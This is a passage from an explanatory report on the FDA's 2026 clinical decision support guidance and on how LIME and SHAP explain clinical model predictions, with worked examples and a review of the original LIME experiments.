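ONC's argument that the FDA looks after the safety of algorithms holds only for tools that the FDA regulates, and Congress has exempted some of them. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision support software is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document dated 29 January, sets out how the agency interprets them:

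1. The software does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms, test results or discharge summary.
3. It supports a health care professional's decision or offers recommendations, without directing the decision.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

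Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* explains that under the FDA's previous guidance, from 2022, software that gave a risk score or a single recommendation failed the third criterion. The agency still holds that a specific output fails it, but does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its examples of such software include a program that estimates the risk of future heart disease and stroke from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and one blood test.

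For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that makers provide the following, either in the software or in its labelling:

- the purpose of the software, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the inputs it needs, how staff should obtain them, why they are relevant and how good the data must be
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested the algorithm, including the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies, so that clinicians can judge whether it suits their own patients
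- relevant information about the individual patient, with a warning about anything unknown, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected values

The first three items are documentation, much like the source attributes, and the last concerns the single prediction. The agency adds that clinicians benefit from understanding how the software applied its logic to the patient, such as by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a treatment guideline. It does not ask for the formula, and it applies the same recommendations to simple, complex and proprietary software, so a black box can qualify in principle.

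Makers may also choose another approach, as long as clinicians can review the basis of the recommendation. One of the agency's examples is a program that suggests follow-up for people with chronic lung disease based on their age and average daily steps. It meets the criterion by describing the analysis in plain language, comparing the patient's steps over time with those of similar people, and pointing out days without data.

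### Why urgent alerts fail

An urgent alert cannot qualify for the exemption, however well the software explains it. The FDA considers that a clinician who has to act at once is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. It also considers that time pressure increases automation bias, which leads people to follow wrong advice or to miss a problem because no alert prompted them. The FDA lists software that detects sepsis from a patient's record and raises an alarm as an example of a device. The tool for heart disease and stroke would lose its favourable treatment if it predicted an event within the next 24 hours, even with the same inputs.

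Cooley, a law firm that advises software makers, calls the FDA's position controversial. Doctors routinely make urgent decisions, and the only evidence the agency cites on automation bias is a 2004 article from an aerospace institute. Later studies of clinicians are more directly relevant.

Software that fails the criterion can still be sold, but it counts as a device and may first need FDA clearance or approval. The FDA can then examine evidence of safety and effectiveness that a clinician at the bedside has no time to read. Exempt software does not need FDA review before a hospital starts using it, so more depends on what clinicians can check for themselves.

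HTI-5 leaves a gap for tools outside device review, where Nonalgorithmic argues that the only federal requirement left will be the rule against discrimination. A maker that wants its tool exempt from device review must still let clinicians review the basis of its recommendations, and following the guidance would mean disclosing much of what the source attributes contained. But the guidance is not binding, and the maker is the first to judge whether its product qualifies.

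### Would a LIME chart be enough?

Suppose a company sells hospitals a deep network that uses the past year of a patient's record to estimate the chance that the patient will die within a year. Doctors use the score to decide which patients to offer a conversation about palliative care, which aims to relieve the suffering of seriously ill people. For each score, LIME fits a small linear model around that one prediction to estimate which features counted most, and a chart beside the score shows the top six.

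The network easily meets the first criterion if it uses only diagnoses, prescriptions and visits. The second is less certain because the FDA expects well-understood and accepted sources to support the relevance of the inputs. Relevance is easy to show for a cancer diagnosis but harder for the number of times a billing code appears. For the third, the nearest example in the guidance is a program that estimates the risk of death within 90 days and one year of a lung transplant. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against that program, but it draws on published clinical evidence. The company would have to argue that a network trained on hospital records deserves the same treatment.

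If the software meets the first three criteria, it must still meet the fourth. A one-year forecast leaves the doctor time to think, so urgency does not rule the software out. But the chart alone would cover only part of what the agency recommends.

| FDA recommendation | What the LIME chart provides | What the company would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, users and patients | Nothing | A statement of all three |
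| Inputs and their quality | The names of six features | The other inputs, where they come from and how complete they must be |
| Development and testing | Nothing | The method, the training data and the test results, including results for relevant groups of patients |
| Information about the patient | An estimate of which recorded facts raised or lowered the score | A warning about missing, corrupted or unexpected data |

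One of the agency's examples supports this reading. A program trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its labelling states the purpose, the users and the patients, and the decision is not urgent, but the FDA still classes it as a device because of three problems taken together. Clinicians cannot tell which information the program uses. They lack details of the development and test data, so they cannot judge whether the results apply to their own patients. They also cannot see the key variables behind a recommendation. A LIME chart would address the third problem and a small part of the first.

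Missing data could mislead a doctor even when a chart shows the reasons for the network's score. For example, a patient's cancer diagnosis may be missing from the record because his specialist works at another hospital. The network gives him a low score, and the chart lists "no cancer diagnosis" among the reasons. The chart may describe the calculation accurately, but it looks the same as the chart of a patient who has no cancer. A note that the record contains no data from other hospitals would do more than the chart to prevent the mistake.

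With the additions in the table, the company could reasonably argue that its product meets the fourth criterion, though the FDA could still disagree. The product might also meet the criterion without LIME if it showed the patient's main data next to those of similar patients, as the program for lung disease does.

The guidance does not set a standard for how closely an explanation must match the model. The agency says some developers may need to run usability tests, which can establish whether doctors understand a chart. But doctors might understand a LIME chart perfectly and still learn the wrong reasons for the score, because the chart describes LIME's small linear model and not the network.

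## How does LIME explain one prediction?

LIME explains a risk score by making thousands of altered copies of the patient's record, running the model on each copy, and fitting a short linear formula to the resulting scores. The weights in that formula are the explanation. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) argues that a model may be too complex to describe as a whole but still behave simply enough around one case for such a formula to imitate it. In a figure showing what a doctor might see, a model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as reasons for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as a reason against it.

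LIME uses only the model's outputs, so it works the same way for a collection of decision trees and for a deep network. Each explanation requires running the model on thousands of invented records, so a hospital with a proprietary model can use LIME only if the vendor's software allows this.

### The algorithm

The original method has six steps.

1. LIME translates the record into yes-or-no facts that a person can read, which Ribeiro and colleagues call the interpretable representation. For a document, each fact might be the presence of a word. For a patient, it might be the presence of a finding such as fever. The model itself may use quite different inputs.
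2. It creates perturbed samples. For each one, it picks at random how many of the patient's findings to keep, keeps that many, and removes the rest.
3. It turns each sample back into a record that the model can read, and the black box gives that record a score.
4. It gives each sample a weight of exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is the distance between the sample and the patient's real record. An unchanged record has a weight of 1, and the weight falls towards zero as *D* grows. The kernel width σ determines how fast it falls.
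5. It chooses at most *K* features with the Lasso, a form of linear regression with a penalty on the total size of the weights. A heavy penalty keeps every weight at zero. As the penalty falls, features enter the formula one after another, until there are *K*.
6. It fits the formula again with only those features and no penalty, because the penalty had made their weights too small.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole task as one expression:

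ξ(*x*) = argmin over *g* in *G* of [ *L*(*f*, *g*, π_x) + Ω(*g*) ]

The loss *L* is a weighted sum of squared errors over all the samples:

*L*(*f*, *g*, π_x) = Σ π_x(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))²

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *x* | The patient's record as the model receives it |
| *f* | The black box, so that *f*(*z*) is its score for the record *z* |
| *G* and *g* | The family of simple models that LIME may use, here linear formulas, and one member of it |
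| *z* and *z*′ | A perturbed record in the model's format, and the same record as a list of 1s and 0s |
| π_x(*z*) | The weight of the sample, exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)²/σ²) |
| *L* | The loss, which measures how badly *g* imitates *f* near the patient |
| Ω(*g*) | The complexity penalty, which is zero for a formula with up to *K* features and infinite for a longer one |
| ξ(*x*) | The explanation, which is the formula *g* with the smallest total of loss and penalty |

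The infinite penalty rules out long formulas. Finding the best short one exactly would take too long, because with 100 features and *K* = 6 there are more than a billion sets of six to try, so LIME uses the Lasso as a shortcut. The computing time depends on the number of samples and the speed of the model, not on the size of the hospital's database. Ribeiro and colleagues needed less than three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from 1,000 decision trees using 5,000 samples, but about ten minutes for one from a large image network.

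"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes two limits. First, the yes-or-no facts LIME uses to describe a case may leave out what the model responds to. For instance, a model that labels brownish photographs "retro" reacts to the colour of the whole picture, and LIME cannot show this by hiding patches of it. If a clinical model responds to the order of two events, a list of which events occurred will not reveal it. Second, the model may be far from linear even close to the patient, and then no linear formula will imitate it well. The software measures the fit on its own samples and returns R², the share of the variation in the model's scores that the formula reproduces, which a hospital could display beside the reasons.

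### A patient with two findings

Suppose a patient has two findings, A and B, and the model gives a risk of 0.80. With A only, the score would be 0.50. With B only, it would be 0.20, and with neither, 0.10. There are just four possible records, so LIME can use each of them once. Let *D* be the number of findings removed, and choose σ = 1.20, which gives weights of 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/16. LIME then looks for an intercept *b* and weights *w*_A and *w*_B that make this sum as small as possible:

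(0.80 − *b* − *w*_A − *w*_B)² + ½(0.50 − *b* − *w*_A)² + ½(0.20 − *b* − *w*_B)² + 1/16(0.10 − *b*)²

The answer is 0.571 for A, 0.271 for B and an intercept of −0.052.

| Findings kept | *D* | Weight | Model's score | LIME's formula | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.790 | 0.010 |
| A only | 1 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.519 | −0.019 |
| B only | 1 | 1/2 | 0.20 | 0.219 | −0.019 |
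| Neither | 2 | 1/16 | 0.10 | −0.052 | 0.152 |

No linear formula can match all four scores, because it has only one weight for A, while in the model A adds 0.40 when B is absent and 0.60 when B is present. The largest error is on the record with neither finding, because that record counts least in the fit. The formula gives that record a negative risk, which is impossible.

The fitted values also depend on σ. If σ is so large that all four records count equally, the fit gives 0.50 for A, 0.20 for B and an intercept of 0.05. If σ is very small, the weights approach 0.60 for A and 0.30 for B. Each of these is how much the score falls when that finding alone is removed from the full record, which ablation measures directly. Both results are correct, but they describe the model's behaviour over different distances from the patient.

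The choice of *K* also affects the explanation. If the chart had room for only one finding, the Lasso would pick A, and the new fit would give it a weight of 0.511 instead of 0.571. The formula would then give this patient a risk of 0.70, although the model's score is 0.80.

A clinician could conclude from the fit with both findings that both raised this patient's score and that A mattered about twice as much as B. If A turned out to be an error in the record, she would know that the score depended heavily on it, and she should have the model run again on the corrected record. She could correct the score by hand with the three-feature logistic regression earlier, but LIME's weights give only an approximation. Subtracting A's weight of 0.571 from the score of 0.80 gives 0.23, close to the model's score of 0.20 without A. Subtracting both weights gives −0.04, but the model's score without either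 finding would be 0.10.

She could not conclude that A would add 0.571 in another patient or that treating A would lower the risk. Nor could she see from the two numbers that A and B reinforce each other. The fit also does not show whether 0.80 is a good estimate. LIME never uses the patients' outcomes, so it would produce the same weights even if the model's scores were worthless.

### Tables of clinical measurements

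LIME can perturb a finding by removing it from the record, but every patient has a blood pressure, so measurements have to be perturbed differently. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes how the standard software does this. By default, the program divides each measurement into four bins, with a quarter of the training patients in each. Suppose the boundaries for systolic blood pressure are 110, 125 and 140, and the patient's pressure is 88, in the lowest bin. The program generates about 5,000 artificial patients by drawing a bin at random for every feature and then a value within that bin. It records a 1 for each feature that falls in the real patient's bin and a 0 otherwise. The linear formula uses these 1s and 0s, so the chart shows entries such as "systolic pressure 110 or lower: +0.12".

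The bins make the chart easier to read but hide differences between values in the same bin. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the explanation depends only on the patient's bins, apart from random variation. Two patients with pressures of 88 and 109 would therefore get the same explanation if their other measurements also fell in the same bins, even if the model gave them very different scores.

The program also draws each feature separately, which produces patients who could not exist. Haemoglobin and haematocrit, for example, are two measures of red blood cells that rise and fall together. With four equal bins, one in eight invented patients has one measure in the top quarter and the other in the bottom quarter. The black box also scores these patients, and LIME fits its formula partly to those scores.

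LIME's documentation gives the default kernel width as 0.75 times the square root of the number of features. A copy of the source code on Hugging Face shows that the program also takes the square root of the published weight, which makes the weights more even. For a model that uses 20 measurements, an invented patient falls outside the real patient's bin on 15 of them on average, which gives a weight of 0.51. An invented patient who differs on all 20 has a weight of 0.41. About 98% of the invented patients have weights between 0.43 and 0.61, so they count almost equally. An invented patient has about a one in a trillion chance of sharing all 20 bins with the real patient.

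With these defaults, a tabular explanation is only weakly local. Garreau and von Luxburg show that when the kernel is so wide that all samples count equally, the weight for low blood pressure equals the average score of invented patients in the lowest bin minus the average score of those in the other three. The weight then measures the general effect of low blood pressure on the model's score, averaged over every combination of the other features. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) likewise found in experiments that sampling from the whole dataset favours global effects over local ones, even with the kernel's weights. If low blood pressure raises the model's predicted risk for most people but not for patients on a certain drug, the chart for a patient on that drug could still list it as a danger.

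A narrower kernel does not always solve the problem. In an experiment in *s-LIME* (2022) on a wine dataset without bins, a width of 0.1 made every weight in the explanation zero. Few samples are close enough to count with such a narrow kernel, so the small penalty in the software's final fit pulls the weights to zero. *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) notes that there is no widely accepted rule for choosing the width when the model's true local behaviour is unknown. Users can also switch off the bins and have the software sample around the patient's own values, but only if they know the option exists.

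The default settings also differ from the published algorithm in that they do not use the Lasso to select features. If the user asks for six features or fewer, the software adds them one at a time. For more than six, it fits all the features and keeps those with the largest effects. The last step is a ridge regression, which penalizes the squares of the weights. Garreau and von Luxburg find that this penalty makes practically no difference with 5,000 samples and the usual width.

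Hospital data often include thousands of diagnosis codes, most of them absent from any one record. If a table is stored in a format that lists only non-zero entries, the LIME software skips the bins and varies only the numerical entries the patient has, so it cannot give the absence of a numerical code as a reason for the score. Two hospitals that store their data differently could therefore get different kinds of reasons when they explain the same model with the same package.

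Despite these problems, the tabular method passes some basic checks. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that when the black box is linear, LIME's weights are proportional to its coefficients. They also prove that features the model does not use get zero weight, apart from sampling noise. For models built from decision trees, however, they find that LIME can produce misleading artefacts. Later tests of fidelity and stability examine how serious such errors are in practice.

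### SHAP

SHAP also gives each feature a number, but the numbers must add up to the difference between the patient's score and a baseline score. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, use the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The method adds the features one at a time, notes how much the score changes with each addition, and averages these changes over all possible orders. With A and B there are only two orders:

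| Order | Change from adding A | Change from adding B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |
| B, then A | 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The two averages add up to 0.70, the patient's score of 0.80 minus the 0.10 for a patient with neither finding. SHAP gives each finding half of the extra 0.20 that the two produce together.

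For any number of features *M*, the contribution of feature *i* is

φ_i = Σ [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] × [ *f*(*S* and *i*) − *f*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other features, |*S*| is the number of features in *S*, and *f*(*S*) is the model's score when only those features are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

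In the example, the absence of a finding is a natural baseline. Blood pressure has no such baseline, so SHAP software usually fills in values from other patients and averages the model's scores. This average becomes the baseline, and the contributions add up to the difference between it and the patient's score. A common shortcut treats the features as independent, which can create the same impossible combinations of haemoglobin and haematocrit as LIME does.

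Lundberg and Lee consider explanations that give each feature one number and add the numbers up. They prove that, among these, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. Local accuracy requires the baseline and the contributions to add up to the model's score. Missingness requires a feature that is absent from the simplified input to contribute nothing. Consistency requires that if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination of features, its contribution does not fall. LIME does not guarantee local accuracy. For the patient with both findings, its formula gave 0.790, while the model's score was 0.80.

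### How Kernel SHAP changes the weights

An exact calculation requires every combination of features, and 20 features have more than a million. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same paper, estimates the contributions from a sample of combinations. It keeps LIME's linear regression but drops the complexity penalty and replaces the weights. If a sample keeps *k* of the *M* features, its weight is

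(*M* − 1) / [ *C*(*M*, *k*) × *k* × (*M* − *k*) ]

where *C*(*M*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* features from *M*. For a patient with four findings, the two methods compare as follows, with the same σ for LIME as before:

| Findings kept | LIME's weight | Kernel SHAP's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | Infinite |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/16 | 1/8 |
| 1 | 1/512 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1/65,536 | Infinite |

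An infinite weight means that the formula must match the model exactly on that record. In the two-finding example, it must give 0.10 with neither finding and 0.80 with both. The records with one finding have equal weights and determine how the remaining 0.70 is divided, which gives 0.50 and 0.20 again. LIME's fit with equal weights produced the same two numbers only because there are just two findings. If a score were 1 when three findings were all present and 0 otherwise, SHAP would give each finding 1/3, while a fit with equal weights would give each 1/4.

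The choice of weights can reverse the sign of a feature's contribution. Lundberg and Lee invented a sickness score that is 5 when a person has only a fever or only a cough, 2 when the person has both, and 0 with neither. For someone with both, SHAP gives each symptom +1. With weights of 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/16, LIME gives each symptom −1.86. People recruited online to divide the credit for the score gave answers much closer to SHAP's than to LIME's.

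That result shows how people like to share credit, which is not always what a doctor needs to know. If the cough was recorded by mistake, removing it would raise the score from 2 to 5, as LIME's negative weight correctly indicates. SHAP's +1 correctly describes the cough's share of the rise from 0 to 2, but a doctor who read it as the effect of deleting the cough would expect the score to fall.

### Why SHAP became more common in clinical papers

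Three reviews found that studies used SHAP more often than LIME. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Explainable Machine Learning Models* found that 70% of studies on detecting depression used SHAP as their main tool, 15% used LIME, and 5% combined the two. *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data* counted 21 studies with SHAP and one with LIME. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* counted nine with SHAP and one with LIME, but 45 with ordinary rankings of feature importance.

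One likely reason is the kind of model that clinical researchers use. *Explainable Machine Learning Predictive Models for Surgical Site Infections* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 47 black-box models with a named explanation method. Researchers used SHAP to explain 27 of them, and 18 of those 27 combined several simpler models, often decision trees. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) introduced TreeExplainer for tree models, which calculates Shapley values exactly and quickly from the structure of the trees. It uses no random samples, so running it twice gives the same answer. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues estimated that sampling methods would have taken almost two days of computing time to explain the predictions in a dataset of 3,939 kidney patients.

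A clinician can also check that the contributions on a SHAP chart add up to the difference between the average score and the patient's score, but LIME's weights can't be checked this way (*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, 2026). In tests on four healthcare datasets, *Explainability in action* (Qureshi, Noor and colleagues, 2026) found that SHAP reproduced a tree model's scores exactly. LIME's explanations used fewer features but matched the scores less closely and varied more between patients. However, SHAP's exact match follows from its definition. In the two-finding example, contributions of 0.35 each would also add up to 0.70, but they would hide that A matters more. *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2023) found that both methods depend heavily on the choice of model and on correlations between features.

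Many researchers also use SHAP to rank the features of the whole model, by averaging each feature's contributions over all patients. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* reports that this was the usual practice in studies of sepsis in intensive care, where few papers connected the explanations to treatment decisions or clinicians' behaviour. SHAP's lead in publications is therefore weak evidence that it serves clinicians better at the bedside. Software upkeep may also have contributed to that lead, since piwheels' *lime* page lists no release of the LIME package after June 2020.

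### Choosing cases to judge a whole model

Ribeiro and colleagues extend LIME from single patients to the whole model with submodular pick, which selects a small, varied set of explained cases. A hospital committee considering a model could read such a set, but it has no time for thousands of cases, and a random handful could all show the same reasons.

The method first explains many cases and puts the absolute value of each weight in a table, with a row for each case and a column for each feature. The importance of a feature is the square root of its column total, so features that matter in many cases count more. The value of a set of cases is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of them, with each feature counted once.

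Suppose a committee has time for two of these four cases, and that every weight is 1:

| Patient | Features in the explanation | Value if chosen first | Value added after patient 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Age, past admissions | 3.15 | 0 |
| 2 | Age, past admissions, cancer | 4.56 | – |
| 3 | Age, cancer | 3.15 | 0 |
| 4 | Low albumin, opioid prescription | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Age appears in three cases and has an importance of √3, or 1.73. Past admissions and cancer appear in two each (1.41), and the other features in one each (1.00). Patient 2 has the highest value, so the method chooses patient 2 first. Patients 1 and 3 would then add no new features, so it chooses patient 4 next, although patient 4 had the lowest value at the start.

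"Submodular" means that a case adds less value, or at most the same, as the chosen set grows. Finding the best possible set is too slow for large collections, but repeatedly adding the case that raises the value most is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the highest possible value. By default, the software explains 1,000 randomly chosen cases and returns five of them, with up to ten features each. Ribeiro and colleagues tested the method by asking paid online workers to choose the better of two text classifiers.

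A hospital committee that reviews five cases with ten features each can see at most 50 features, while a model based on health records may have thousands. The method gives little importance to a feature that affects only a few patients, such as pregnancy in a pneumonia model, so that feature may never appear. The method also ignores whether a feature raises or lowers the score. Once it has selected a case in which asthma raises the risk, it assigns no added value for that feature to a case in which asthma lowers the risk, even though this contradiction might be the most useful thing the committee could see.

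## What did the authors of LIME argue and test?

Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME to help people decide when to trust a model and when not to. Their argument has five premises:

1. People will not use a model, or act on its predictions, unless they trust it.
2. Trusting one prediction enough to act on it differs from trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use.
3. Accuracy on held-out data, the cases that developers keep back from training, is not enough to show that a model deserves trust.
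4. People usually know something about the subject, so they can judge a model's reasons if they can see them.
5. A short list of reasons can describe faithfully how a model behaves around one case.

They conclude that explaining a prediction helps people decide whether to act on it, and that explaining a varied set of predictions helps them decide whether to deploy the model. The argument depends most on the last two premises, because an explanation is of little use if the reader cannot tell a good reason from a bad one, or if it gives reasons the model did not use.

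### Trust and deserved trust

The first premise holds best for people who are free to ignore a model. Lee and See (2004) write in *Trust in Automation* that people tend to rely on automation they trust and reject automation they do not, but that trust does not completely determine reliance. For instance, staff at Singapore General Hospital treated CARES-ML as a procedure to complete, although they had little evidence that it helped patients.

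A hospital also needs its staff to distrust a bad model, and an explanation may have the opposite effect. Ribeiro and colleagues cite Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), *The role of trust in automation reliance*, to show that explanations make people more willing to accept automated systems. Participants looked for a camouflaged soldier in slides of terrain, with help from an automated aid. After seeing the aid make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable one. If they learned why the aid might err, they trusted it and relied on it more, even when it did not deserve their trust. That explanation concerned the aid's errors in general rather than a single prediction, but the result shows that greater trust alone would be poor evidence that LIME works. The LIME paper's experiments with people avoid this problem, because in each one the right response is to reject or repair a bad model.

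Someone can also trust a model without trusting a particular prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on an image network that had mistaken an acoustic guitar for an electric one. The explanation highlighted the fretboard, which looks much the same on both instruments. They argue that this should increase trust in the network because its mistake was reasonable.

### How held-out accuracy misleads

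Ribeiro and colleagues give three reasons for doubting a good test result. Information that will not be available in practice may have leaked into both the training and held-out data. Conditions may change after the developers collect the data. The test may also measure the wrong thing, such as clicks on a website's recommended articles when those articles drive readers away in the long run.

The LIME paper's example of data leakage is a dataset in which a patient's identification number predicted the diagnosis. The example appears to come from a 2008 contest on breast cancer detection, which Perlich, Melville and colleagues (2008) describe in *Breast Cancer Identification*. Among patients with numbers below 20,000, 36% had cancer, compared with less than 2% of the others. The organisers had combined records from different periods to obtain more cancer cases, and the numbers could be used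 to tell which group a patient came from.

One task was to list as many patients as possible who were certainly healthy. Models that used the patient numbers listed about 1,100 patients before wrongly including a woman with cancer, while models without them usually made that error within the first 200 or so. The held-out data had the same leak, so using the patient numbers also improved scores in testing. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that an explanation would have exposed the leak by listing the patient number among the reasons for a prediction.

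### The doctor and the flu

Their main example of how people judge reasons is medical. In their flu figure, a doctor sees sneezing and headache among the reasons for a prediction, compares them with what she knows about flu and the patient, and then accepts or rejects the prediction. In O'Reilly's *Introduction to Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, they add that no doctor would operate on a patient merely because "the model said so".

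The figure illustrates how LIME might help and is not the output of a real flu model. The symptoms it lists, sneezing and headache, fit a cold as well as flu, so a doctor who finds these reasons sensible still doesn't know whether the prediction is right. She learns more if one of the listed reasons is absurd, or if she knows that the headache began after a fall.

### Four demands on an explainer

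Ribeiro and colleagues set four requirements for any method of explaining predictions:

- It must be interpretable for its particular audience. A specialist may be able to read a small network of probabilities, while a layperson may prefer a few weighted features.
- It must be locally faithful, which means that it matches how the model behaves for cases close to the one in question.
- It must be model-agnostic, so that it works with any model, including future ones.
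- It should give a global view of the model, which LIME does by selecting a varied set of explained cases.

It is hard for an explanation to be both easy to understand and faithful to the model, because only a complete description of the model is perfectly faithful, and that is usually too long to read. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that some models are interpretable without a separate explainer, and that researchers had proposed them especially for medicine. They object that such models can be less accurate or less flexible, and that a score with five to ten features is unsuitable for classifying text.

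### Experiments with simulated users

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on models that classified book and DVD reviews, 2,000 of each, as positive or negative by the words they contained. To check whether LIME identifies the words a model relies on, they trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any review, so they could see which words mattered. LIME's explanations, also limited to ten words, included more than 90% of those words on average for both kinds of model.

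This is good evidence that LIME can identify the relevant words in a simple model. It does not show whether the weights had the right size or sign, or whether LIME does equally well on a complex model, where nobody has a list of correct answers. The researchers also used 15,000 samples for each explanation, three times the software's default.

A second experiment simulated a person deciding whether to trust a prediction. The researchers labelled a random quarter of the words untrustworthy. A prediction counted as untrustworthy if removing those words changed the model's answer. The simulated user saw only the explanation and subtracted the weights of any untrustworthy words in it. Suppose LIME's formula gives a review a 70% chance of being positive, and 30 points of that come from an untrustworthy word. Without the word, the formula gives 40%, so the answer changes to negative and the simulated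 user rejects the prediction.

The table shows how well these judgements identified the trustworthy predictions for four kinds of model and both sets of reviews. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, and the best possible score is 100.

| Source of the explanation | F1 |
|---|---|
| LIME | 91.8 to 96.7 |
| Parzen, which imitates the whole model at once and uses its slope near the case | 81.7 to 94.3 |
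| Greedy removal of the most influential words until the answer changes | 45.0 to 58.1 |
| Words chosen at random | 14.2 to 14.8 |

A third experiment simulated a choice between two models. The researchers added ten meaningless features to the reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of the reviews of one class and 20% of the other, so a model could learn to rely on it. In the final test data, each appeared in 10% of the reviews of both classes. The researchers trained pairs of models whose validation accuracy was almost identical but whose test accuracy differed by at least five percentage points. A simulated user looked at a few explanations, marked every meaningless feature in them as untrustworthy, and chose the model with fewer predictions that depended on the marked features. Over 800 runs, the user picked the better model most reliably when LIME produced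 the explanations and its method for selecting varied cases chose which ones to show.

In both simulations, the simulated user recognises a bad feature on sight. The results show that LIME can present such features to a reader, but not that a real reader would notice them.

### Experiments with crowd workers

For the human experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues used a well-known collection of online posts about Christianity and atheism. They trained one classifier on the original posts. It relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The researchers trained a second classifier on a version without many of these words, then tested both on held-out posts and on 1,638 new web pages, half on each subject.

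| Training data | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Someone who looked only at the held-out posts would choose the wrong classifier, which did little better than chance on new pages. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, saw explanations from both classifiers side by side. Each worker saw six documents, each with up to six words highlighted, then chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. The four groups of 100 workers differed in the explanation method and in how the researchers had selected the documents. Most workers in every group chose correctly, and the group that saw LIME explanations of a varied set of documents did best. Singh, in *Explaining Black-Box Machine Learning Predictions*, gives the share who identified the better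 model as 89%.

Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study that makes this result more impressive, in which people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the same collection and still missed its serious problems. But Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment had no group that chose without explanations, so it does not measure how much the explanations added. Testing the classifiers on the new web pages also showed which was better, without any explanations. A hospital could test a model the same way on data from another hospital, but it would not learn which features caused the errors.

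In the next experiment, workers repaired the worse classifier. Ten people each read ten explained documents and marked words for deletion, and the researchers retrained the classifier separately without each person's marked words. Five new people then worked on each of the ten resulting classifiers, and five more on each of the 50 that followed, which produced 250 classifiers. A round took 3.6 minutes on average. When the documents shown were varied, each sequence of three workers removed about 200 words, and accuracy rose on the new web pages, which none of the workers had seen. At least half of the workers agreed on 174 of the 200 words.

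### Wolves, huskies and snow

In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier then predicted "wolf" for any picture with snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, but the classifier had called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same pictures with explanations that highlighted the snow and answered again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had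 named snow or the background.

| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

At least 13 students named the snow only the second time they were asked, a large change for such a small group. Some of the change may have come from looking at the pictures twice, which the test could not rule out because no students answered the questions again without seeing explanations. The test also had no good classifier for comparison, so it could not show whether students judged classifiers better or just became more suspicious of any classifier. Twelve students had already suspected the snow the first time, and the two mistakes pointed to it.

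Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, ran a larger test with such comparisons. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some of the classifiers relied on an irrelevant signal the researchers had planted in the training pictures. Participants without a warning about such signals gave these classifiers a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with any of three explanation methods. The explanations made them more doubtful, but not enough to reject the classifiers. Among participants with a warning, only one method lowered the median to 2, and it measures how far a model relies on a concept the user has named in advance.

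Adebayo and colleagues' study suggests that people find it much easier to confirm a suspicion than to discover a flaw they have not thought of. They did not test LIME, so the study does not overturn the husky result. In a separate test with X-rays of hands, methods that highlight parts of an image could reveal a model's reliance on a hospital's name tag, but they also tended to highlight the tag when the model did not rely on it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare explanation methods and argues, more optimistically, that some of them may reveal unknown signals.

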